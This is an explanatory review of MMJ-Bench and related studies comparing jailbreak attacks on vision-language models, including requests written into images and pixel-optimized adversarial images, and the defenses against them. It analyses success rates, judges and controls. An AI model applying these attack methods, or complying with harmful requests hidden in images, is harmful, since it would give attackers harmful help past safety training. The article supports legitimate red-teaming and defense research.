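# MMJ-Bench: comparing jailbreak attacks and defenses on vision-language models

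## What MMJ-Bench tests and how its pipeline works

MMJ-Bench is a benchmark for jailbreak attacks on vision-language models and defenses against them. In it, Weng, Xu and colleagues at ShanghaiTech University (2025) ran six published attacks and four published defenses on six open models, using the same harmful requests and measures throughout. Their code is public.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design as having three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a connector converts those numbers into the form in which a language model represents text. The language model then processes the picture and the user's words together and writes the answer. Developers usually use a language model that already has safety training, meaning training to refuse harmful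 requests. According to Gong and colleagues, most popular open VLMs were released without a rigorous safety assessment of the assembled system.

A jailbreak is an input that an attacker builds to get harmful help that a model's safety training should make it refuse. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) trace the term to the practice of breaking the restrictions on a locked device, such as a phone, to install unauthorized software. Gong and colleagues define a jailbreak as a reworked request that is more likely to get a useful answer than the plain request.

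### Why images make jailbreaks easier

Weng and colleagues give three reasons why VLMs are easier to jailbreak than language models alone. A VLM inherits the weaknesses of the language model it contains. Its second input channel adds more ways to attack it. Image input is also continuous and very large, and the language model's safety training covers it poorly. This last reason matters most for the benchmark because all six attacks work through the image.

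"Continuous" here means that small steps are possible. An attacker can shift a pixel's color slightly, calculate whether the model has moved closer to complying and, if so, continue in the same direction. Text can't be adjusted this gradually because replacing one word with another is always a jump. Qi and colleagues also compare the number of possible inputs. A small image that takes up 32 units of input in the model MiniGPT-4 has about 10^362,507 possible pixel settings, while 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 have 10^128 possible combinations. In their experiments, searching for an attack text took roughly 12 times as much computation as searching for an attack image.

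*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well safety training works when a prompt includes an image. Several models received 750 harmful instructions, first as text alone, then with a blank image, then with a harmful picture that matched the instruction. The open model LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 26% of the instructions with text alone, 54% with the blank image and 68% with the harmful picture. The figures were 0%, 23% and 31% for Google's Gemini Pro Vision, and changed little for OpenAI's GPT-4V, at 4.8%, 3.9% and 7.2%. Adding an image therefore doesn't always undermine safety training, although it did in most of the models tested.

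### Results that nobody could compare

Each early paper on these attacks used its own data, models and measures, so their reported success rates can't show which attack is strongest. Gong and colleagues reported an average success rate of 82.5% for their attack on six open models, using 500 harmful questions they generated with GPT-4. Li and colleagues reported 90% for theirs on LLaVA-1.5, using their own 750 instructions and a different model to judge harm. In *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) prepared attack images on one family of models and tested them on others, with success rates from 28% on LLaVA to 59% on MiniGPT-v2.

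Separate papers also disagree on simpler questions, such as whether an unrelated image weakens a model's refusals. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also tested LLaVA-1.5 and found that harmful questions paired with an unrelated photograph succeeded only about 5% of the time for illegal activity and 2% for hate speech. They concluded that an unrelated image leaves refusals in place. Li and colleagues, however, found that even a blank image doubled the rate of harmful answers. The two papers used different questions, images and judges, any of which could explain the disagreement.

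Evidence on defenses had the same problem. Gong and colleagues changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, and found that this did not stop their attack. Liu and colleagues found that a prompt telling the model to reject malicious questions made their attack significantly less successful.

The nearest earlier attempt at a common test was JailBreakV-28K, which Weidi Luo and colleagues published in 2024. It tests whether attacks on language models carry over to models that also take images. *JailDAM* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, describes it as starting from 2,000 harmful queries and containing 20,000 text jailbreaks and 8,000 image jailbreaks. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a later and larger benchmark, lists it with ten models, five attacks and no defenses. The same comparison lists three defenses for Gong and colleagues' dataset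 and one for Liu and colleagues', but those papers were testing their own attacks. Weng and colleagues call MMJ-Bench the first benchmark with a comprehensive collection of both attacks and defenses. The claim seems fair if it means that MMJ-Bench tests a range of other people's attacks and defenses against each other.

### Collecting the data

The pipeline has four stages: data collection, the making of jailbreak cases, response generation and evaluation.

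Weng and colleagues took their harmful requests from HarmBench, a dataset that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024 for testing whether models refuse. They used its 200 "standard behaviors", each a text request that is harmful by itself. Only the attacks add images, so MMJ-Bench does not cover requests that become harmful only when the text and picture are combined. The optimization-based attacks also need an ordinary image to alter. A second dataset, MM-Vet, supplies harmless image questions, which show how much a defense worsens a model's answers in normal use.

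### Making the jailbreak cases

Weng and colleagues chose attacks by popularity and whether the source code was available. They listed seven and tested six, leaving out the "image hijacks" of Luke Bailey and colleagues. They sorted the six into two groups of three.

Generation-based attacks put the harmful request into a newly made image and leave a harmless-looking text prompt.

- **FigStep**, from Gong and colleagues, turns the request into an image of written text. It exploits the ability of VLMs to read and follow instructions in a picture, where the language model's safety training has little effect. The attacker needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send a query and read the answer, as any user can.
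- **MM-SafetyBench** is the name of Liu and colleagues' benchmark and also of the attack in it. The attack uses an image related to the subject of the request, and it too needs only black-box access. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a relevant image activates the part of the model that links vision to language, which developers typically train without safety data.
- **Hades**, from Li and colleagues, hides the harmful term in the image, adds a generated picture that amplifies the harm, and then adds an image with optimized pixels. The last step needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker can inspect a model's internals and calculate with them.

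Liu and colleagues built their attack in several forms, and MMJ-Bench uses only the one that combines a generated picture with written words. Their own results suggest that the words do most of the work. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model the average success rate was 41% with text alone and 45% with a generated picture. It was about 72% with written words in the image, whether or not the picture was there too. (The 41% is high because the test includes requests for legal, financial and health advice, which the model nearly always answered.)

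Hades only partly fits the group of generation-based attacks. Weng and colleagues say they followed the full method, with its optimized image, so an average over the group includes an attack that also uses optimization.

Optimization-based attacks adjust an image's pixels until the model tends to comply with a harmful request, which is written plainly in the text prompt.

- **VisualAdv**, from Qi and colleagues, is a single image that works with many harmful requests, including kinds that played no part in its preparation. The attacker needs white-box access to some model, and can then try the image on others. MMJ-Bench has three versions. ADV-16 and ADV-64 alter an ordinary image within a tighter and a looser limit on the change to each pixel. ADV-inf starts from random noise and has no such limit.
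- **ImgJP**, from Niu and colleagues, is also one image for many requests. Its preparation uses white-box access to several models at once, which improves the odds that the image will work on a model the attacker cannot inspect.
- **AttackVLM** comes from Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. It queries the target model many times with slightly different images and estimates from the answers which changes help. It needs only black-box access, but to a model that will tolerate the repeated queries.

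Zhao and colleagues designed AttackVLM to make a VLM give a description chosen by the attacker, such as a sports car when the picture showed an armchair, rather than to jailbreak it. Their method first prepared the image on models they could inspect, then sent queries to the target. MMJ-Bench uses only the query step and applies it to jailbreaking, so its AttackVLM scores describe only part of the original method, used for a different purpose.

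### Generating the responses

The six target models come from four families: LLaVA-v1.5-7b and LLaVA-v1.6-7b, MiniGPT4-7b and MiniGPT4-13b, InstructBLIP, and Qwen-VL. The endings 7b and 13b give the language model's size in billions of parameters. Weng and colleagues picked these models because security researchers use them widely, both to simulate attacks and to develop defenses. This choice keeps the benchmark close to the earlier literature but leaves out commercial systems such as GPT-4V, the most resistant model in Li and colleagues' tests.

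The models differ in how much their developers changed the language model when adding vision. Gong and colleagues report that MiniGPT4's developers trained only the connector, while LLaVA-1.5's also trained the language model further. Li and colleagues found that more retraining was associated with weaker safety. When instructions came with harmful pictures, a fully retrained LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 68% of them, compared with 63% for a version with lighter retraining. The gap is small, but it means that the target models were not equally safe to begin with.

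Several attacks rely on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect and use to prepare an image for attacking other models. The choice of surrogate affects how to read the scores.

| Attack | Surrogate in MMJ-Bench | Targets that are also surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep, MM-SafetyBench | None needed | None |
| Hades | None named | Unknown |
| VisualAdv (all three versions) | MiniGPT4 for the LLaVA models, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL; InstructBLIP for the MiniGPT4 models | None |
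| ImgJP | MiniGPT4-7b, MiniGPT4-13b and MiniGPT-v2 together | MiniGPT4-7b and MiniGPT4-13b |
| AttackVLM | None; the attack queries the target itself | None |

The paper gives the second ImgJP surrogate as "MiniGPT4-14b", almost certainly a typo for 13b. If so, ImgJP had white-box access to two of its six targets and had to transfer to the other four, while VisualAdv had to transfer to all of its targets. ImgJP could therefore score higher on the MiniGPT4 models without being the better method. The benchmark also does not exactly reproduce the setup of Niu and colleagues, who used three versions of MiniGPT-4 as surrogates.

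Zhao and colleagues note that transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate is to the target. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both used the language model Vicuna, and LLaVA-1.5 also uses a version of it. Qwen-VL uses a different language model, so an image prepared on MiniGPT-4 may well fail on it even if Qwen-VL's safety training is weak.

Weng and colleagues ran the attacks on each model without a defense, and then again with each defense that suited the attack and the model. The four defenses are VLGuard, JailGuard, AdaShield and CIDER. There are eight attacks, counting the versions of VisualAdv separately, and six models, which makes 48 combinations and 9,600 answers without a defense.

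### Evaluating the answers

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful queries for which a judge rules that the model's answer was harmful. Weng and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(D_h) = \frac{1}{|D_h|} \sum_{(x_i, x_t) \in D_h} I\big(F(x_i, x_t)\big)$$

Here $D_h$ is the set of attack cases and $|D_h|$ is their number. Each case pairs an image $x_i$ with a text $x_t$. $F$ is the model, $F(x_i, x_t)$ is its answer, and $I$ is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. The judge is either GPT-4 or a classifier from HarmBench, and the paper reports a score for each judge. For the MM-Vet questions, GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1 and the pipeline averages the grades.

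FigStep on Qwen-VL gives the highest ASR in the benchmark, 0.855 with GPT-4 as judge. With 200 queries, that is 171 answers judged harmful and 29 judged harmless:

$$\frac{171}{200} = 0.855$$

Each of the 200 queries changes the score by 0.005. If the queries were a random sample of harmful requests, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.05 for this score and about ±0.07 for a score near 0.5, so small differences in score are weak evidence for ranking the attacks.

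The formula also leaves out the comparison in Gong and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak, so it counts harmful answers the model would have given without any attack. These could make up a large part of the score for a model such as LLaVA-1.5, which gave harmful answers to about a quarter of Li and colleagues' instructions with no image. Estimating what the attack adds requires a control, such as the same request with an empty image.

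### Versions and age

Not every version of the paper includes such a control. Weng and colleagues posted the first preprint in August 2024 and added control rows in an October 2024 revision. The version in the proceedings of AAAI 2025, a large conference on artificial intelligence, does not have those rows.

All six models were released in 2023 and early 2024, and later benchmarks are larger and test other models. *OmniSafeBench-MM* covers 18 models, 13 attacks and 15 defenses. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models that were state of the art in September 2026, and compared their written reasoning with their final answers. The MMJ-Bench scores show how open models and published attacks performed in 2024, but not how often an attack would succeed on a VLM in use at the end of 2026.

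## What the attack success rates measure

The table gives each attack's average ASR across the six models under each judge. The last two rows are the October 2024 revision's controls, in which the models received the harmful requests without any attack.

| Input | Type | ASR, GPT-4 as judge | ASR, HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Generation-based | 0.517 | 0.251 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Generation-based | 0.391 | 0.222 |
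| Hades | Generation-based | 0.541 | 0.264 |
| ADV-16 | Optimization-based | 0.415 | 0.365 |
| ADV-64 | Optimization-based | 0.395 | 0.366 |
| ADV-inf | Optimization-based | 0.441 | 0.398 |
| ImgJP | Optimization-based | 0.461 | 0.421 |
| AttackVLM | Optimization-based | 0.423 | 0.381 |
| Text alone | Control | 0.292 | 0.226 |
| Blank image | Control | 0.445 | 0.399 |

Weng and colleagues concluded that attack success varies by model and that no model resists every attack. The choice of judge also matters, because generation-based attacks do better with GPT-4 as judge and optimization-based attacks do better with the HarmBench classifier. They also concluded that a low attack success rate does not necessarily mean a model has strong safety training.

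### Differences between models

The averages don't show how much an attack's success rate can vary between models. With GPT-4 as judge, FigStep scored 0.855 on Qwen-VL and 0.84 on LLaVA-v1.5, but only 0.195 and 0.22 on the two MiniGPT4 models. ImgJP had nearly the opposite pattern, with 0.625 and 0.655 on the MiniGPT4 models and 0.08 on Qwen-VL.

| Model | Average ASR (GPT-4 / HarmBench) | Most successful attack, GPT-4 | Most successful attack, HarmBench |
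|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7b | 0.599 / 0.497 | FigStep, 0.84 | AttackVLM, 0.625 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7b | 0.433 / 0.312 | Hades, 0.565 | MM-SafetyBench, 0.345 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.258 / 0.167 | FigStep, 0.855 | FigStep, 0.42 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.466 / 0.303 | Hades, 0.64 | ADV-64, 0.475 |
| MiniGPT4-7b | 0.416 / 0.289 | ImgJP, 0.625 | ImgJP, 0.51 |
| MiniGPT4-13b | 0.517 / 0.433 | ADV-inf, 0.735 | ADV-inf, 0.65 |

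(The paper prints 0.393 as the GPT-4 average for MiniGPT4-7b, but the eight scores behind it average 0.416.)

To explain the pattern, Weng and colleagues suggest in the conference version of the paper that a model with better visual understanding is more exposed to generation-based attacks, because it has to read the picture before it can follow the request in it. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench fit this explanation, since both scored highest on Qwen-VL, which also has the best MM-Vet score of the six models. Hades scored lowest on Qwen-VL, at 0.3, but it includes an optimized image, and every optimization-based attack did badly on that model.

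Qwen-VL has the lowest average ASR under both judges, partly because five of the eight rows in the average are optimization-based, three of them versions of VisualAdv. Counting VisualAdv only once raises Qwen-VL's average under the GPT-4 judge from 0.258 to about 0.32, which is still the lowest. The average doesn't show that FigStep succeeded on Qwen-VL more often than any other attack did on any model.

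Weng and colleagues infer that an attacker could jailbreak any of these models by combining attacks, but they didn't test a combination. An attacker who tries several attacks in turn will succeed at least as often as one who uses only the best of them, but how much more often depends on whether the attacks fail on the same requests. The evidence is also weaker under the HarmBench classifier, where no attack on LLaVA-v1.6 scored above 0.345.

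### Why the judges rank the attacks differently

GPT-4 gave generation-based attacks an average attack success rate 0.17 to 0.28 higher than the HarmBench classifier did. For optimization-based attacks, GPT-4's average was only 0.03 to 0.05 higher. The classifier gave the higher rate in seven of the 30 combinations of an optimization-based attack and a model, but in none of the 18 with a generation-based attack. A stricter standard for harm in GPT-4 therefore doesn't fully explain the differences.

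GPT-4 judges whether an answer contains unsafe content, using instructions printed in the preprint that include one example each of an unsafe and a safe answer. It receives only the answer, without the request or the picture, so it can't check whether the answer does what the attacker asked.

The choice of judge matters most when the harmful material is in the image. A model may describe the picture or copy its text without giving any help. Weng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 counts such a description as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier may count it as harmless because it doesn't answer the query. The judges have less reason to differ on optimization-based attacks, where the image usually has no harmful content to describe.

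With FigStep on Qwen-VL, for example, GPT-4 counted 171 of the 200 answers as harmful. The classifier counted only 84, an ASR of 0.42, so the two disagreed on at least 87 answers. InstructBLIP is a more direct test of the explanation because, according to Weng and colleagues, it merely repeated the text in FigStep's images. The ASR was 0.54 with GPT-4 and 0.14 with the classifier, as one would expect if GPT-4 counted many of the repetitions as harmful.

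The claim that generation-based attacks do better under GPT-4 evaluation holds for Hades and FigStep, but not for MM-SafetyBench, which has the lowest GPT-4 average of all eight rows. Under the HarmBench classifier, every optimization-based attack beats every generation-based one.

Weng and colleagues advise researchers to report results from more than one judge. They don't report checking either judge against human ratings, so we can't tell from the disagreement alone which is more accurate. A judge that considers the request seems better for measuring whether an attacker gets useful help. GPT-4's score is closer to measuring how often the answer contains any harmful material.

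### Most attacks do no better than a blank image

Adding a blank image to the harmful text raised average ASR from 0.292 to 0.445 with GPT-4 as judge, and from 0.226 to 0.399 with the HarmBench classifier. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that even a blank image can weaken refusals, and it sets a high baseline for the attacks to beat.

Under the HarmBench classifier, only ImgJP has a higher average attack success rate than the blank image, 0.421 against 0.399. ADV-inf scores 0.001 below the blank image. ImgJP's lead is about 26 more harmful answers out of 1,200. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.04, nearly twice the lead. With GPT-4 as judge, Hades, FigStep and ImgJP all score higher than the blank image, but ImgJP's lead is only 0.016.

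ImgJP's lead under the classifier also comes mainly from InstructBLIP, where it scored 0.43 and the blank image scored 0.105. On the other five models, the blank image averages about 0.46 and ImgJP about 0.42, and no other attack does better than ImgJP. The blank image scored higher than ImgJP on both MiniGPT4 models, which were among ImgJP's surrogates.

InstructBLIP is an exception. All five optimization-based rows score higher than the blank image on this model, from 0.27 to 0.475. The attack images may have overcome refusals that the blank image left in place. The blank image may also have made InstructBLIP give short or irrelevant answers, which would lower the control score without any refusal. The ASR can't distinguish between these explanations.

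The blank image is a better control for some attacks than for others. An optimization-based attack should differ from the control only in its image. FigStep also differs in the wording and location of the request, so its low classifier score doesn't show that its image has no effect.

Even for optimization-based attacks, the comparison assumes that the text and other settings were identical. The paper's description of its experiments doesn't explain how Weng and colleagues ran the controls. A difference in the text prompt, or in how the models chose among possible answers, could shift the scores by more than ImgJP's lead. The controls are good evidence that a large share of the measured ASR doesn't depend on the attack, but they can't reliably show exactly how much each attack adds.

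### Why attack images transfer poorly

VisualAdv depends on transfer from surrogate models, as does ImgJP for most of its targets. A month before the first MMJ-Bench preprint, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) reported that such transfer is very hard to achieve.

They tested more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. Their judge, Claude 3 Opus, scored whether answers were both harmful and useful to the attacker. They also compared each optimized image with the same image before optimization to measure what the optimization added.

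An image prepared on one model always jailbroke that model but had little or no effect on others, even models with the same image encoder or language model. Schaeffer and colleagues then prepared single images on groups of eight models at once. Each image jailbroke all eight models but none outside the group.

Transfer improved only between very similar models. In one experiment, four models started from identical components and differed only in some added training data. An image prepared on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Images prepared on eight near-copies of a target came close to the maximum score, but they failed on a version whose developers had first trained the connector between vision and language separately. This suggests that the connector matters for transfer.

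Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that jailbreak images may fail to transfer to other models because there are so many possible images. Their images had about 10^2,000,000 possible pixel settings, while a well-known text attack had at most about 10^100 possible texts to search. With so many images available, the search can easily find one that exploits peculiarities of one model, or of eight, and that image would be unlikely to work on others. This is a conjecture, and they say that a different way of optimizing the image might have produced transfer.

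Their results conflict with those of Niu and colleagues, who reported successful transfer for ImgJP. Schaeffer and colleagues point to several differences in method:

- Niu and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it did not open with a standard refusal phrase, so nonsense could count.
- They gave no refusal rates without the attack, and their result for LLaVA was close to the rate of harmful answers that Schaeffer and colleagues found in their own models without one.
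- Many of the reported differences were around 5 percentage points, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw swings of 10 points from chance alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues also took one of Niu and colleagues' examples of successful transfer, gave LLaVA the same request with no image, and got an almost identical answer.

MMJ-Bench uses stricter judges than Niu and colleagues, and its controls support the criticism. The exception is InstructBLIP, which has the same image encoder as MiniGPT-4 and can use the same language model, so it may be similar enough for some transfer. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that shared components were not enough for transfer, and AttackVLM, which uses no surrogate, also had a higher success rate than the blank image on InstructBLIP.

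Weak transfer can't explain all the low scores in the MMJ-Bench table. ImgJP did worse than a blank image on the MiniGPT4 models, even though both were used to prepare it. The simplest explanation is that these models already complied so often with a blank image that an attack could add little. AttackVLM queried Qwen-VL directly and still scored only 0.07 with GPT-4 as judge.

### Low scores from misunderstanding

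FigStep did badly on the MiniGPT4 models, with classifier scores of 0.06 and 0.115. Weng and colleagues looked at the answers and concluded that this was because MiniGPT4 misunderstood the task, not because of safety training. It took the prompt as a request to produce an image and replied that it was a text-based model. InstructBLIP also misunderstood the task and copied the words in the picture.

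Other scores support this interpretation. ADV-inf reached 0.65 on MiniGPT4-13b under the classifier, and the blank image scored higher than ImgJP's 0.6 on the same model. A model that gives harmful answers to more than 60% of plainly written harmful requests doesn't have strong refusals. If its developers improved how well it reads images but not its safety training, FigStep would probably succeed more often.

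MMJ-Bench gives examples of models misunderstanding their inputs but doesn't report how often this happened. FigStep succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts on MiniGPT4-7b, a rate of 0.06. If the model had misread 150 of the images, the rate among the 50 it understood would be 0.24. Without a count, readers can't tell which figure better describes the model's safety.

The benchmark *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) does separate the two. It tested 16 newer models on 16,320 cases each. The cases combine 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction, as ordinary text or as writing in the image. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and 4 or more counted as a successful attack. It also flagged answers that showed the model had misunderstood the task, such as those that only copied out the text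 in a picture.

Wang and colleagues use the flag to calculate a conditional ASR, which leaves out the misunderstood cases:

$$\mathrm{CASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $N_{\text{success}}$ the number of successful jailbreaks and $N_{\text{mismatch}}$ the number of misunderstandings. When the instruction was written in the image, the models misunderstood about 5,400 of 130,560 cases, or 4.14%. The ordinary ASR was 40.59% and the conditional ASR 42.34%. When the instruction was given as text, the two rates were 50.70% and 50.89%, respectively.

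Misreading therefore explains less than two points of the ten-point gap between text and image requests. The newer models mostly understood the writing in the images but still complied less often than with plain text. This differs from what Weng and colleagues described for MiniGPT4 and InstructBLIP, so putting a request in an image no longer reliably makes it more effective.

GPT-5's flag matched the judgment of human experts on 96.3% of the answers they checked. But GPT-5 flagged only 2.26% of answers overall, so a small error rate could noticeably change the count of misunderstandings.

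### Images and wording in newer models

Wang and colleagues also tested control images, and a blank image had a much smaller effect than in MMJ-Bench. It raised average ASR by 2.19 percentage points, from 34.77% with no image to 36.96%. Random noise and a nature photograph each added less than one point. In MMJ-Bench, the blank image added about 15 points with GPT-4 as judge and 17 with the classifier. Newer models may handle irrelevant images better, but the two benchmarks also used different requests and judges.

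Relevant pictures had a larger effect. An image of a document that appeared to authorize the request added the most, 12.96 points. An identity credential added 10.47, and a picture of something dangerous added 8.45. Wang and colleagues suggest that signs of authority make a request look legitimate. None of the six MMJ-Bench attacks was designed to test this.

Wording affected attack success more than the picture did. With the harmful aim unchanged, the gap between the most and least successful of the six wordings exceeded 40 points. This is a serious problem for any comparison of generation-based attacks with a blank image, because those attacks also change the text. *OmniSafeBench-MM* makes the related criticism that MMJ-Bench and other earlier datasets don't distinguish requests for advice from direct instructions or deceptive prompts.

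The newer results also confirm that models differ widely. Average ASR in MMJailBench ranged from 2.17% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.96%. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family scored 19.84% and 62.02%, so one model's result is weak evidence about others in its family. GPT-5 was also the judge, which could have favored it, although its harmfulness ratings agreed closely with those of human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

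## How far the four defenses reduce attack success

All four defenses lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) in MMJ-Bench, but by very different amounts. With VLGuard, AdaShield-A or CIDER, average ASR was 0.12 or less for every attack that Weng and colleagues tested against that defense. With JailGuard, it ranged from 0.117 to 0.265. VLGuard is proactive, meaning that developers build it into a model before use. The other three are reactive and act when an input arrives.

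### How each defense works

VLGuard is a dataset for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, built it from 977 harmful and 1,023 safe images. Each harmful image has one instruction and an answer explaining why the image is harmful. Each safe image has two instructions, a harmless one with a helpful answer and a harmful one with a refusal, which brings the total to about 3,000 examples. From these, the model learns to look for harm in both the image and the text.

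Fine-tuning on these examples alone made LLaVA-1.5 refuse many harmless questions, so Zong and colleagues added 5,000 ordinary examples from the model's original training data. FigStep's success rate then fell from 90.4% to zero, where any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. Fine-tuning with text-only safety examples left the rate at 87%, so the improvement depended on the images in the training data.

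Weng and colleagues fine-tuned four models for one epoch, a single pass through the data. They also added 5,000 ordinary examples from the training sets of MiniGPT4 and LLaVA-v1.5. They left out InstructBLIP because it has no official fine-tuning scripts, and they give no result for MiniGPT4-13b.

AdaShield, which Yu Wang, Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues published in 2024, adds a protective prompt before the user's text. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), the prompt tells the model to check the image and the instruction for unsafe intent, refuse if it finds any, and otherwise answer normally. AdaShield-S always uses the same handwritten prompt. In AdaShield-A, a separate language model repeatedly rewrites that prompt using a small set of malicious queries to produce a pool of prompts for different kinds of attack. AdaShield-A then picks the most suitable prompt from the pool for each input, according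 to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025). It can also skip the prompt if the input looks harmless. AdaShield doesn't change the model, so it works only if the model follows the prompt.

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) detects attacks by making several altered copies of an input, sending them all to the model and comparing the answers. The answers to a harmless question should stay much the same, but altering an attack can break it, so the model may comply with some copies and refuse others. JailGuard flags the input if the answers differ by more than a set threshold.

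Zhang and colleagues developed 18 ways of altering text and images for JailGuard. MMJ-Bench uses only one, rotating the image by a random angle of up to 180 degrees, which Weng and colleagues say had the highest detection rate in the original paper. In the 2025 journal version of *JailGuard*, however, a combination of three alterations worked better than any single one and reached 82.9% accuracy on image inputs. MMJ-Bench may therefore underestimate what JailGuard can do.

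CIDER detects images made by optimization-based attacks. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that optimizing an image for an attack moves it closer in meaning to harmful requests. Removing noise from the image partly reverses this. CIDER first uses LLaVA-1.5's encoders to turn the text and the image into lists of numbers, and calculates how similar the two lists are. It then runs 350 steps of noise removal and repeats the calculation every 50 steps. CIDER flags the input if, at any of these points,

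$$\cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{original}}) - \cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{denoised}}) > \tau$$

Each $E$ is one of the lists of numbers, $\cos$ measures their similarity and $\tau$ is the threshold. Xu and colleagues set $\tau$ so that 95% of ordinary images would pass when paired with harmful requests. At that threshold, CIDER detected 79.69% of 800 test cases that used attack images from Qi and colleagues.

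Detecting an attack doesn't by itself prevent a harmful answer, so Weng and colleagues added a step to both detectors that refuses any flagged input and passes the rest to the model unchanged. Xu and colleagues' own version of CIDER already did this.

### What remained after each defense

The table gives average ASR under the HarmBench classifier, the only judge Weng and colleagues used for the defenses. VLGuard's averages cover four models, and the other defenses' cover six. A dash means they didn't test the combination.

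| Attack | No defense | VLGuard | AdaShield-A | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0.251 | 0.085 | 0.009 | – | 0.120 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.222 | 0.075 | 0.020 | – | 0.117 |
| Hades | 0.264 | 0.029 | 0.028 | – | 0.155 |
| ADV-16 | 0.365 | 0.026 | – | 0.043 | 0.241 |
| ADV-64 | 0.366 | 0.036 | – | 0.120 | 0.265 |
| ADV-inf | 0.398 | 0.026 | – | 0.028 | 0.259 |
| ImgJP | 0.421 | 0.023 | – | 0.027 | 0.208 |
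| AttackVLM | 0.381 | 0.008 | – | – | 0.196 |

(The paper prints 0.163 for JailGuard against Hades, but the six scores behind it average 0.155.)

VLGuard worked much better on the two LLaVA models than on Qwen-VL, a difference that its averages obscure. The classifier found no harmful answers among the LLaVA models' 3,200 responses to the eight attacks. On Qwen-VL, VLGuard lowered FigStep's ASR only from 0.42 to 0.33, and MM-SafetyBench's from 0.27 to 0.25. JailGuard, the weakest defense overall, did better than VLGuard on Qwen-VL against seven of the eight attacks.

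Weng and colleagues don't explain why VLGuard did so little for Qwen-VL. One possible reason is that the added ordinary examples came from other models' training data. Another is that the fine-tuning settings suited Qwen-VL less well. Zong and colleagues' main fine-tuning results were for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, so they don't show whether VLGuard works on Qwen-VL.

AdaShield-A reduced FigStep's ASR on Qwen-VL to zero. Even AdaShield-S, which uses a handwritten prompt and appears only in the preprint, cut it to 0.07. Across all six models, AdaShield-S left average rates of 0.031 for FigStep, 0.035 for MM-SafetyBench and 0.072 for Hades, so the simple prompt accounts for most of AdaShield-A's effect. On Qwen-VL, however, Hades succeeded slightly more often with the handwritten prompt (0.16) than without it (0.11).

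### The ranking depends on what is compared

Weng and colleagues call VLGuard the most effective defense because it had one of the two largest reductions in ASR for every attack. That criterion is easy to meet because, apart from the AdaShield-S results in the preprint, they tested only three defenses on each attack except AttackVLM, where they tested two. VLGuard could place in the top two just by beating JailGuard.

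The averages also cover different models. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT4-13b, which VLGuard's averages leave out, were more vulnerable than average to optimization-based attacks. CIDER's reductions look larger partly because they include these two models, where ASR had further to fall. Comparing only the four models that all the defenses share gives a clearer ranking:

- **Generation-based attacks:** AdaShield-A did better than VLGuard on all three. It left average rates of 0.006 for FigStep, 0.017 for MM-SafetyBench and 0.012 for Hades, against 0.085, 0.075 and 0.029 for VLGuard.
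- **Optimization-based attacks:** VLGuard did better than CIDER on all four that both faced. It left rates of 0.023 to 0.036, against 0.028 to 0.091 for CIDER. The gap was under 0.015 for every attack except ADV-64.

In the published ranking, CIDER comes first against ADV-16, ADV-inf and ImgJP, and VLGuard comes first against Hades. All four results reverse on the shared models, although most of the differences are small.

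AdaShield-A and CIDER were also each tested only against the type of attack they were made for. Their low averages don't show how they would perform against the mixture of attacks a deployed model would face. VLGuard and JailGuard were tested against both types.

The number of test requests also seems to differ between defenses. With 200 requests, every rate must be a multiple of 0.005, but many of the rates for CIDER and AdaShield-A are not. CIDER's rates fit 160 requests, which matches how Xu and colleagues set the threshold on 40 HarmBench requests and tested on the other 160. AdaShield-A's rates fit 175, which suggests that Weng and colleagues used 25 requests to refine its prompts. AdaShield-S needs no such preparation, and its rates fit 200.

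Both numbers are inferred, since Weng and colleagues state neither. Keeping preparation and test requests separate is good practice, but it means the rates with and without these defenses come from slightly different sets of requests.

CIDER is more closely connected to the benchmark than the other defenses are, because Yue Xu and Wenjie Wang co-wrote the papers on both. MMJ-Bench therefore isn't an independent test of CIDER. The overlap doesn't show bias, and Weng and colleagues rank VLGuard above CIDER overall.

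### Why JailGuard protected some models so little

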